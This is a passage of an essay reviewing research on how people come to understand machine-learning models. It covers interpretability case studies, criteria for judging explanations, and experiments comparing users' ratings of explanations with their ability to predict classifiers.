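Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), argue for trusting some observations in mechanistic interpretability before anyone can test them formally. They begin by noting that the field is immature. Researchers in a mature science know which hypotheses are worth comparing and which measurements would distinguish them, but in interpretability even the idea that models have features is up for debate. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, so no experiment designed to choose between the items on the list could have found the right one. Researchers have to look at the data and notice what needs explaining before they can design such experiments.

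Olah and Jermyn also warn against relying on a number before checking that it tracks the property of interest. Their example comes from their own group's research on dictionary learning, a method for breaking a network's activations down into features. One variant of the method looked promising on summary statistics, and the researchers realized that it had led them astray only when they looked at the features themselves. This is a single anecdote from people arguing for qualitative research, but in this case the researchers' impression was a better guide than the statistics.

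To decide whether such an impression reflects something real, they propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a measurement artefact and must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands what. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope, because a lens can distort an image but can't produce row upon row of little compartments.

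The inference works by comparing how likely the pattern would be if an account were right with how likely it would be if the account were wrong:

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × P(pattern | account right) ÷ P(pattern | account wrong)

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 100 that her account is right. A pattern is certain to appear if the account is right and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing if it is wrong. Seeing the pattern moves the odds to 100 to 1 in favour. If the pattern would appear half the time even when the account is wrong, seeing it only moves the odds to 1 to 50, however striking it looks.

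Olah and Jermyn note that some saliency methods produce maps that look highly structured but mostly reflect the structure of the original image. A map that traces the outline of a dog may show only that there was a dog in the picture. Before treating a map's structure as evidence about the network, a researcher has to rule out every other source of the pattern, including the input.

Cherry-picking is also less of a concern when a pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. If noise has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a pattern in any one unit, a researcher who looks at 1,000 units should expect to find about one such pattern. If the chance is one in a billion, the probability of finding one among the 1,000 units is only about one in a million. This is why Olah and Jermyn say Hooke's cells would have been a real discovery even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported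 them.

But ruling out noise doesn't settle which account of a pattern is right, because a pattern that two accounts both predict doesn't favor either one. Olah and Jermyn accept this about one of their own examples, the weights between curve detectors in an image network. They say people could argue about the interpretation, but "there's clearly something there". Their principle gives stronger support to a researcher's sense that she has found something than to her sense that she understands it.

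### Writing the curve detectors by hand

Curve detectors are units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curved edges at particular orientations. Nick Cammarata, Olah and colleagues studied them in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021). On their account, a curve detector adds up evidence from earlier units that respond to lines and simpler curves, giving positive weights to units whose preferred orientation fits the curve and negative weights to those whose orientation conflicts with it. Detectors tuned to rotated versions of the same curve have correspondingly rotated patterns of weights.

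The regular pattern is the kind of structure that a sense of understanding may signal. Cammarata and colleagues then used their account to write the weights of a small network by hand, without any training, and its curve detectors responded to curves much as the trained ones did.

Writing a curve detector's weights by hand forces a researcher to choose exactly how strongly an ill-fitting line should count against a curve, a detail she could leave vague while still feeling that she understands. Mistakes in her account can also become hard to overlook, because units built on it could respond to straight lines or miss curves altogether. Other people can run the network too, whether or not they share her confidence.

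The match doesn't prove that the whole account is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. Two networks could respond to the same curves through different steps, so researchers have to compare the weights and earlier activations as well as the final responses. Cammarata and colleagues had also studied the trained detectors closely before writing their own, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about units they had never seen would be. Curve detectors are also a small, unusually tidy part of an older image network. Rebuilding a language model's behaviour by hand from an attribution graph, a diagram of how its features influence one another and the output, would be far harder.

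### From a good feeling to stated criteria

Most explanations don't come with a hand-written replica, so researchers need other ways to decide which ones to believe. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, describes two teams that studied how the same network performed an algorithmic task. Each team produced an apparently valid explanation, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent with each other. If both teams felt that they understood the model, at least one was mistaken.

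Their explanatory-virtues framework is meant to replace personal preference in such cases. It draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science to list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation must describe a step-by-step causal process in the model and make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that meet both requirements, the framework gives most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

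Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation assigns to data that nobody had when the explanation was formed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with accuracy, which is the fit to data already available, and compare it to a model's performance on a held-out test. A researcher can feel that an explanation is excellent because it fits everything she has seen, and fruitfulness is the criterion most likely to show that she is wrong.

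An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it don't improve the balance between fit and complexity. The framework scores this balance as

log(accuracy) − complexity

and counts an explanation as hard to vary if no nearby explanation scores higher. Take an invented account on which a unit detects dogs' faces. Measured in bits, its log accuracy is −10 and its complexity is 20, for a score of −30. The unit then turns out to respond to a few cats, so the researcher adds an exception that improves the fit by 2 bits and costs 6 bits of complexity. The new score is −34. The exception has made the account worse, even if it makes the researcher feel better about it. An exception that improved the fit by 8 bits at the same cost would have been worth adding.

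Another criterion, co-explanation, covers part of what people mean when they say that everything fell into place. It measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time. Suppose two units each activate for half of all images, and the explanation is that the same earlier unit drives both, so they always activate together. Under this explanation, the probability that both activate for an image is 1/2, while multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1/4. The ratio is 2, so an image that activates both provides one bit of co-explanation.

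People's sense of a good explanation already follows some of these properties. In the research Liquin and Lombrozo review, people generally prefer explanations that apply broadly and, under some conditions, simple ones. But they also rate explanations higher for being long or for including neuroscience that experts consider irrelevant. Stating the criteria lets a researcher keep the useful preferences and discard the rest.

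Assessing an explanation's simplicity still requires judgment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three ways to measure it, which can rank the same explanations differently, and they leave a clear definition to future work. They define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, so researchers still have to find out whether simpler explanations of neural networks are more likely to be right.

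### Guiding a search and certifying its result

The main objection is that a feeling of understanding can help researchers choose which explanations to test and still be a poor reason to believe them. Suppose a researcher considers 100 possible explanations of parts of a network, of which 10 are right. She gets the feeling of understanding for 8 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. If she tests only those 26, she will find 8 right explanations, about three times as many as she would expect from testing 26 at random. But 18 of the 26, or 69%, are wrong, so neither she nor anyone else should accept an explanation just because it feels right to her.

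Gopnik's theory depends only on the claim about search, as does most of Olah and Jermyn's essay. They write that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. They think an observation can certify that some structure exists, but they leave its interpretation open. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't rely on the feeling to certify anything. They want stated criteria because an explanation can seem plausible and still be a complete confabulation.

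This defence works better for a feeling that starts a search than for one that ends it. If "hmm" leads a researcher to examine a unit that turns out to be uninteresting, she has lost an afternoon. If "aha" makes her stop testing and write up her explanation, she has in practice treated the feeling as proof, even if she would never defend it as such. Keil's stopping signal is therefore harder to defend than Gopnik's curiosity, unless the researcher treats "aha" as a reason to begin testing.

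Grimm thinks the sense of understanding is more than a guide to search. He thinks people have a very good chance of identifying what really depends on what if they have accurate background beliefs, plenty of varied data and good intellectual habits. But he rejects the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's stronger view that it is impossible to understand something without understanding that one understands it. In his counterexample, a refrigerator has stopped working. You notice that the cord is unplugged and feel that you understand why, but somebody had unplugged it after a short circuit, for fear of fire. From the inside, this mistake feels just like understanding. Someone deciding whether to trust a researcher's sense of understanding would therefore have to examine her assumptions, data and methods, because her confidence alone can't show whether Grimm's conditions hold.

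## The case that predicting a model is not understanding it

Supporters of the third position argue that a prediction score, like the feeling of understanding, is an imperfect sign of understanding, because someone can predict correctly for a wrong reason or for no reason she could state. They deny that a researcher probably understands a network if her account of it keeps predicting new cases correctly, a claim that both people who distrust the feeling and people who defend it can accept.

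### Newton's dice

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil give a famous example in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. In November 1693 Samuel Pepys, the diarist, wrote to Isaac Newton to ask which of three bets was the best:

- A: throw six dice and get at least one six.
- B: throw twelve dice and get at least two sixes.
- C: throw eighteen dice and get at least three sixes.

Pepys favoured C. Newton answered that A was best, and he was right. The easiest way to check is to work out how often each bet loses. A loses only if there are no sixes, B loses with no sixes or one, and C loses with none, one or two. (The 153 in the last row is the number of ways to choose two dice out of eighteen.)

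| Bet | Chance of losing | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5/6)^6 = 0.335 | 0.665 |
| B | (5/6)^12 + 12 × (1/6) × (5/6)^11 = 0.112 + 0.269 | 0.619 |
| C | (5/6)^18 + 18 × (1/6) × (5/6)^17 + 153 × (1/6)^2 × (5/6)^16 = 0.038 + 0.135 + 0.230 | 0.597 |

Newton calculated the first two chances exactly and told Pepys that the third would be smaller still. The short reason he gave was that the player who takes bet A "has all the chances of sixes on his dyes for his expectation", whereas a player who needs two sixes gets nothing for throwing one.

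*Isaac Newton as a Probabilist* (Stigler, 2006) showed that Newton's reason is wrong. The reason doesn't depend on how likely a six is, so it should also apply to weighted dice. But if each die has a 1 in 4 chance of landing on six, A wins with probability 1 − (3/4)^6 = 0.822, and B wins with probability 1 − (3/4)^12 − 12 × (1/4) × (3/4)^11 = 0.842. B is now the better bet, but anyone who relied on Newton's reason would choose A. Newton saw that a single six is no use to B, but he overlooked the extra sixes that don't increase A's payout. With fair dice, about 40% of A's wins include two or more sixes.

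A correct reason has to mention averages. With fair dice, each bet asks for exactly the number of sixes that the dice produce on average. The chance of getting at least the average number is somewhat above one half, and the excess shrinks as the number of dice grows. Stigler approximates the chance for N dice as

1/2 + (0.4 × 1.07)/√N

which gives 0.67, 0.62 and 0.60 for the three bets. With the weighted dice, A needs one six when the average is 1.5 and B needs two when the average is three. Both bets now ask for less than the average, and throwing more dice makes it more likely that the player gets there. The correct reason also carries over to other fair dice. According to *On an identity by Chaundy and Bullard. II. More history* (2012), the two mathematicians in its title proved that the chance of winning falls in the same way for fair dice with any number of faces.

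Newton's arithmetic would also have worked for weighted dice if he had replaced 1/6 with 1/4. Only the reason he gave was wrong, and people seem not to have examined it closely because the arithmetic was correct. Several mathematicians and historians discussed the letters from the late 1950s onwards, but Stigler found none who had noticed the mistake. He suggests that some accepted an unclear argument because the calculation was sound, and that others may have seen the problem but hesitated to accuse Newton of error when he had the numbers right.

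### Success as a reason to stop looking

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil generalize from cases like this, claiming that accurate prediction itself produces an illusion of understanding. When a model predicts well, scientists tend to think they know the cause of what they are predicting and stop looking for a better model. They are even more likely to stop if earlier research supported the model. Successful prediction would then be a signal to stop searching, as the feeling of understanding is on Keil's account.

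One of their examples comes from Simon Newcomb, who pointed out in 1886 that fever and quinine consumption rise together because people take quinine where fever is common. Someone who thought quinine caused fever could have predicted correctly which regions had the most fever, but would have been badly wrong about what would happen if everyone stopped taking the drug.

Aircraft wings are a less clear-cut example. Engineers have mathematical models of wings that work well, but some engineers admit they can't explain why. Other experts reply that the equations of fluid dynamics already provide the explanation. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil answer that having the equations isn't deep understanding, and point out that manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels.

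The essay argues from examples and reports no experiment, so it does not measure whether scientists' sense of understanding rises when a model predicts well, or by how much.

### Right predictions from a wrong idea

A large experiment on lay people shows how often correct predictions come from a wrong idea of how an algorithm works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact*, asked 1,250 people in the United States to work out how a social media feed ranked its posts. The researchers assigned each person to one of 25 ranking algorithms. Participants first studied a feed of political posts, with highly ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked ones at the bottom. They practised with feedback, and then predicted without feedback which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, where guessing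 would have been right 50% of the time.

Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm well only if the idea behind it came readily to mind, formed a single concept, and was applied the same way by the person and the algorithm. Participants got 85% of predictions right for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% for the other twenty. Average accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the twenty.

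Complexity made much less difference. People did well on a feed that ranked posts by writing quality, as scored by the large language model GPT-4o, and badly on one that simply counted first-person pronouns. They could judge for themselves which of two posts was better written, so they didn't need to know how GPT-4o arrives at a score. Similarly, anyone who can tell cats from dogs can predict the output of a good cat-and-dog classifier without knowing how it works.

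The third condition makes part of this result true almost by definition. If a person and an algorithm apply the same concept with the same results, the person will predict the algorithm correctly. It is less obvious that people could identify the concept at all from a ranked feed in a 20-minute study.

Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked, and two researchers scored each description from 0 to 3 for how well it matched the real algorithm. People with a complete match got 97.5% of their predictions right, and people whose description was completely wrong got 55%. Good predictions were therefore a fairly good sign that someone could describe the algorithm correctly. But a complete match only required correctly stating what the feed ranked by, so a participant could answer "writing quality" without knowing what happens inside GPT-4o.

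However, about 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly even though their descriptions matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. The algorithm one woman was predicting used a ratio of likes, retweets and views, but she mostly put the post with fewer words first and got 87% right. Two people predicted the pronoun-counting feed almost perfectly by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old.

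They had found accidental correlations in the researchers' collection of posts. The correlation was perfect in the feed ranked by likes, where ranking by replies, retweets or views would have put every pair the researchers compared in the same order. Someone who thinks that replies determine the ranking would get a perfect score on those pairs, and more pairs of the same kind would not expose her mistake. Her predictions would fail as soon as somebody changed a post's likes but not its replies.

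### Predicting a model and working with it

Someone who predicts a model's answers for the right reasons may still not notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was linear, meaning it multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. One version used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the multipliers, and others saw only the model's answer. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so that only the model's appearance differed between groups.

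In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact version with its multipliers predicted the model's output most accurately. Their advantage over the other groups was large, about 0.9 standard deviations based on the reported test statistic.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the multipliers corrected this price *less* than people who could not. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again, at about 0.3, in the second experiment with 750 people.

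People who couldn't see the multipliers tended to predict that the model's price would be lower than it was, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this mistaken prediction then moved people's own estimates towards a more sensible price.

Having to guess the model's price first can't be the whole explanation. In the fourth experiment, none of the 800 people had to do so, and those who saw the multipliers still corrected the model's prices less. The difference largely went away when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the researchers again found no reliable difference. They conclude that the multipliers probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the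 apartment.

These results are strong evidence that a good prediction score doesn't guarantee good use of a model, but weaker evidence that the score fails to measure understanding. To correct the price, people had to notice that three bathrooms are odd for one bedroom and have some idea of what a buyer would pay, and neither is knowledge about the model. The warning helped them without teaching them anything more about how the model worked. The researchers, who were looking for a fault when the participants were not, had found this one from the multipliers, because they could see at once that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

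*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with the kind of decision it is supposed to stand in for. In both main experiments, people saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI explained its judgments for half of the plates by showing four plates it identified as similar, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

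In one experiment, people predicted the AI's judgment, while in the other they were shown its recommendation and explanation and made their own judgment. Trust ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the AI that were right (183 people) | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI, when predicting it | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Own decisions that were right, when the AI was right (65 people) | 78% | 81% |
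| Own decisions that were right, when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, when deciding | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People caught the AI's errors more often when they saw similar plates than when they saw a list of ingredients, a difference of 15 percentage points. The prediction scores alone did not show this difference. Nor did the ratings, since the people making decisions felt that they understood the AI about equally well with both explanations, and 63% of them preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

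The researchers attribute the mismatch to mental effort. People who have to predict what the AI will do must study its explanation, but people who have to judge a plate can skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar plates, so people making decisions may have skipped the lists more often. The researchers didn't test this directly, but they asked 11 other people to think aloud while making decisions, which makes it harder to ignore an explanation. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the prediction experiment had.

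Another possible reason is that it was too easy to do well on the prediction task without learning about the AI. Participants saw the true fat content of every plate, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Anyone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored about 75%, more than the 64% participants scored. When the AI's explanation was faulty, they got only about 40% right, which is worse than guessing, so many of them probably did expect the AI to be correct.

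Balancing the items, as Hase and Bansal did, would have removed that shortcut. But it might not have made the task a better guide to people's decisions, because participants did about equally badly with the two explanations even on the faulty items (40% and 41%).

### Which cases to test

None of these studies gives a reason to go back to ratings. Supporters of the third position would instead ask people to do harder things with a model:

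- Say what happens when someone edits an input to break the usual correlations. A tester could raise a post's likes, leave its replies alone and ask whether the post moves up the feed.
- Say what happens when someone changes the model. If the multiplier for bathrooms were zero, which apartments would change most in price? If a researcher switched off one unit of a neural network, which outputs would change?
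- Predict unfamiliar cases, such as Newton's bets with weighted dice.
- Find faults, by saying where the model will go wrong or whether a particular output is a mistake.

Popowski and colleagues propose similar tasks for future studies of social media, such as asking whether people can change a post to get it ranked higher. They note that people often need to understand an algorithm's internals to spot its errors, which their own test didn't require.

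As with Hase and Bansal's balanced items, the score depends on the mix of cases. The woman thinks replies determine the ranking, when it really depends on likes. She would score lower if a tester included more pairs in which one post has more likes and the other has more replies, even though her idea of the feed would be the same.

People who favour prediction tests can reply that almost everything on the list is a prediction. Saying what a model will do with an edited input is counterfactual simulation, which experimenters already use. Saying what a network will do without one of its units is a prediction about a slightly different network. On this view, the problem with many existing tests is that they cover too narrow a range of cases. The example of Newton's dice supports the reply, because a what-if question about weighted dice exposed his mistake. Ylikoski's view of understanding as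 the ability to answer what-if questions supports it too.

The reply removes much of the disagreement. With a wide enough range of cases, the two sides would fail both the woman who relies on replies and someone who relies on Newton's reason.

They could still disagree about people who get their answers by calculation. Newton's arithmetic works for weighted dice as well as fair ones. A researcher who has a copy of a network can find its output for any input, with any unit switched off, by running it. She could pass a prediction test that covered every such case without knowing why the network behaves as it does.

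A defender of prediction tests can require her to predict from her explanation alone, without running the copy. Chen and colleagues similarly told annotators to base their answers on what a model's explanation implies. But the defender then concedes part of the third position, because correct answers now count only if they follow from the explanation.

Finding faults also takes more than predicting the model. A fault is a mismatch between the model's output and the world, so someone could predict every price the apartment model will give without realizing that one is absurd. How much this matters depends on what people need their understanding for. Popowski and colleagues contrast someone who browses a feed for entertainment with someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. The first can manage with a rough idea that the feed ranks by engagement and pushes down inappropriate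 content, but the second may need to know exactly what the algorithm treats as inappropriate.

Testers also can't check every case. A model with only 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2^100 possible input combinations, or about 10^30. Testers have to choose cases in which a wrong explanation would fail, so they have to suspect what might be wrong with it. A tester who also believes that the feed ranks by replies has no reason to change the likes separately, and would give the woman a perfect score.

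## Do users' ratings of explanations track their ability to predict a classifier?

The three positions differ on the value of felt understanding, and part of the difference is factual. If users who rate an explanation highly also predict the model better, their ratings are useful evidence even if they are too high. Otherwise, asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor way to choose between explanations.

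Few experiments can answer this question because few measure both felt and tested understanding. The tables in the survey by Rong and colleagues list 22 papers that measured felt understanding and 25 that tested understanding, but only nine are in both lists. Among studies that compared explanations with no explanations, eight found that explanations raised felt understanding and three found no clear rise. For tested understanding, eight papers report a gain and seven report no gain or a loss. Four papers are in both of these groups because their results varied with the method or the task.

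This comparison is mostly between studies with different users and models, so we can't tell from it whether the people who gave high ratings were the ones who predicted badly.

### Gains and ratings for five methods

Hase and Bansal measured both in the same people. They trained 32 undergraduates, who had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. Some students took a second test with different material, and the final data contain 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The students predicted neural networks that classified either film reviews (text) or records of people's circumstances (tabular data), where the network had to say whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five explanation methods:

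- LIME listed the five words or facts that contributed most to the output, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- Prototype was itself a neural network. It classified each input by finding the most similar of its stored examples, and it showed the user that example.
- Decision Boundary edited the input step by step until the output changed.
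- Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without explanations of its original outputs and then with them.

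Before they saw any explanations, students got about 63% of predictions right on text and 71% on tabular data. Only two gains in accuracy were clear. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (about 1 to 18).

Even these two gains are less certain than they look. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, testing each method separately by type of data and type of test. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would appear significant even if none of the methods had any effect.

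Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) add an objection to the design in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Every student made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have raised the second score. If it did, the true gains are smaller than the reported ones. Practice can't explain why most of the gains were so small, though fatigue might.

### How far the ratings went with correct predictions

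Students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. In the counterfactual test, they rated the explanation of the original output and predicted the output for the edited input, so Hase and Bansal could check whether students were more likely to predict correctly when they rated the explanation higher.

The study found no evidence that users' ratings of explanations tracked their ability to predict the classifier. In 640 responses about film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in users' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). In 515 responses about tabular data, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3.

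These intervals do not establish that ratings and accuracy are unrelated, because each includes a change of 5 points per step as well as zero. If accuracy rose by 5.2 points per step, users who rated an explanation 7 would be about 31 points more accurate than users who rated it 1, a difference that would matter to anyone choosing between explanations. If accuracy fell by 2.9 points per step, the most satisfied users would be about 17 points less accurate than the least satisfied. The data are compatible with either, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not shown there is no association.

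Some people give high numbers to everything, so raw ratings also reflect rating habits. Hase and Bansal therefore repeated the analysis with each student's ratings measured against that student's own average. On text, a rating one standard deviation above that average went with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points in prediction accuracy. This analysis comes closer to testing whether people can tell which explanations to rely on, but its result is just as uncertain.

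The analysis also has a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. It relates ratings to whether students predicted correctly after seeing an explanation, not to whether the explanation helped them. If an edited review is so easy that everyone can predict the classifier's output without help, they will still predict correctly after seeing a useless explanation of the original review. Students might reasonably rate that explanation low, and the analysis would count their low ratings as a failure to track success.

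Another approach is to compare the methods. The gains below combine the forward and counterfactual tests and are in percentage points.

| | Mean rating, text | Gain, text | Mean rating, tabular | Gain, tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +0.99 | 5.36 | +11.25 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.71 | 4.99 | +5.01 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.68 | 4.20 | +1.68 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.93 | 4.61 | +5.27 |
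| Composite | 4.47 | +3.80 | 5.10 | +0.33 |

The evidence from tabular data is mixed. LIME had the highest rating and improved students' predictions by far the most, but students gave the second-highest rating to Composite, which helped least.

The rank correlation between the five methods' ratings and gains is 0.4 on text and 0.3 on tabular data, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Five methods are too few for these numbers to mean much. Shuffling the five gains at random would give a correlation of at least 0.4 about a quarter of the time. Leaving out LIME changes the correlation to 1 on text and −0.4 on tabular data.

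The orderings are also doubtful. The five gains on text are within 6 points of one another, but each has a margin of error of more than 9 points. LIME's average rating on text has a margin of error of about 1.5 in either direction, so its true average could be below all the others.

### An explanation that helped and some that didn't

One of Hase and Bansal's test items shows how an explanation can affect a prediction. The model had classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. It also classified the edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two," as positive. Among students given LIME or Prototype explanations, three of six responses were right before the explanations and five of six afterwards.

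LIME's explanation gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit had not changed. The only notable negative word was "sucks", and the edit replaced it with the similar word "bothers". A student could reason that nothing important had changed, so the output would stay the same. Prototype supported the same conclusion by showing a review whose writer found a film not great but perfectly acceptable. It also marked "but" and "funny" as important words.

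The other item was the review of a "bittersweet film, simple in form". The model classified it as positive until the edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and "human events" to "devoid events". Only seven of 13 responses were correct after the explanations, and none of the methods improved on the earlier score.

Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply without that word. Decision Boundary showed a different edited review that the model would classify as negative, but it was hard to tell whether the two edited reviews shared anything that affected the model's prediction. Prototype showed a similar review without marking any word as important.

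LIME's explanation was misleading. It listed five words, including three that the edit had changed, and gave each a weight below 0.04. The starting value, before adding any words, was 0.91. A student who read this correctly would have concluded that none of these words mattered much and that the output would stay positive, but it became negative. That student would have understood the explanation and might honestly have rated it as clear, but would still have predicted wrongly because it missed what the output depended on.

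### Ratings before and after people see their scores

Chromik and colleagues tracked people's ratings more closely in their loan study. Besides the 107 crowd workers, they tested 40 people from a university mailing list over a video call with a moderator. Both groups rated their understanding of the model after each stage, except that the moderated group skipped the first.

| Rating given after | Crowd workers | Moderated group |
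|---|---|---|
| Studying the model's predictions alone | 4.33 | – |
| Studying them with SHAP explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an account of how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing how many they got right | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The crowd workers had seen only a table of applicants and risk estimates when they gave their first rating, yet they already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale. The explanations raised that rating by less than half a point. Chromik and colleagues didn't test predictions at that stage, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved predictions as well as ratings.

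The eight questions were hard. Six asked which of five ranges contained an applicant's predicted risk of default, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would average 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or just under 1.9 correct answers. The crowd workers averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85, so both groups had learned a little.

The crowd workers' ratings fell clearly only when they saw their scores. Writing an account of the model did not reliably change their ratings, although writing explanations lowered ratings in the original experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. It did lower ratings in the moderated group, where 48% of participants dropped by at least one level. The moderated group also spent longer on every stage, including almost 11 minutes on writing, compared with under 7 for the crowd workers. Chromik and colleagues suggest that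 the crowd workers relied on quick impressions. But the groups also came from different places, and only one had a moderator watching, so the extra effort may not be why the moderated group's ratings fell after writing.

People's reactions to their scores roughly indicate what they had expected. Those in the moderated group who got four of the eight right did not lower their ratings on average, while crowd workers lowered theirs even with five right. Chromik and colleagues take this to mean that the crowd workers had expected to do better. During the test, crowd workers were also more confident in their predictions than the moderated group, but they made larger errors.

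This is good evidence that the crowd workers overrated their understanding. However, Chromik and colleagues had no comparison group that gave the same series of ratings without taking the test. Some of the changes might therefore come from answering the same question repeatedly, although repetition doesn't easily explain a sudden fall of a whole point just after people saw poor results. It is also unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate, since someone who lowers their rating because of a low score might lower it just as far after an unlucky run of questions.

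The study also provides little evidence about discrimination, because the scores varied about as much as they would by chance. If every crowd worker had a one-in-three chance of answering each question correctly, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.33, and the actual figure was 1.20. Some questions may have been easier than others, which would reduce the variation due to chance and leave room for real differences between people. Even so, an eight-question test on which most people do slightly better than guessing can't reliably identify those who understand the model best, so a rating that did identify them would look little better than one that didn't.

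### When explanations help people predict

Ratings can track predictive success only if some people predict better than others, or some explanations lead to better predictions than others. Two experiments that tested predictions show how much these differences depend on the model and the task.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave explanations a better chance to help than most studies do. Its 173 crowd workers spent about 90 minutes with a model that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, so participants couldn't do well by trusting their own judgment. They guessed the model's output for each review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer, and could see the effect of each change as they typed. The average participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

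The participants still could hardly predict the models' outputs. One model was linear, basing its output on a weighted sum over the words in the review. People who saw the weights predicted 54.5% of its outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who saw no explanation and about 50% for guessing. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −2 to +7 points, so a modest benefit is possible. The other model was BERT, an early language model that the researchers had adapted to this task. Accuracy was 57.1% with no explanation and ranged from 55.7% to 60.5% with the various explanations, but none of the differences was clear.

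The linear result is surprising because researchers often treat linear models as easy to understand. In the apartment-price experiments, people did learn to predict a linear model that used two facts about each apartment. But a hotel review can contain a hundred words, and few people could remember all their weights or add them up in their heads. The score may also understate what participants learned, because it included guesses from early in the session, when they had seen few explanations.

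Some explanations did help people edit reviews. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, highlighted words according to its weights, and showed people the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each answer. After the explanations were removed, these people's edits changed BERT's answer for 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for people who had never had an explanation. LIME explanations did not help. When the classifier was itself a linear model, people who had seen its weights lowered its confidence by about 3 points more than those who had not, but this result was borderline.

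A person who knows that a few words make a review look fake can remove them even if they can't weigh up the rest of the review. If participants had rated their understanding, a high rating from someone in the most successful group would have looked unjustified on the prediction test but fairly well justified on the editing test. Whether ratings track success may therefore depend on which kind of success the experimenter measures.

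Colin and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task in experiments with images. They recruited 1,150 people and used three sets of photographs. Participants studied images with the model's outputs and, in most groups, one of six kinds of heat map. They then predicted the model's outputs for new images without heat maps. The figures below are averages over three rounds.

| | No explanation | Best of the six heat maps |
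|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 85% |
| ImageNet photographs, half of them misclassified | 60% | 60% |

In the first set, the model used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. A heat map that highlighted the snow gave people a simple rule to apply to the next photograph. Non-experts found the leaves hard to tell apart, and a map could show them where to look. With ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, people had to work out when a generally accurate model would be wrong. None of the six kinds of map helped, and people who saw one of them got only 54% right.

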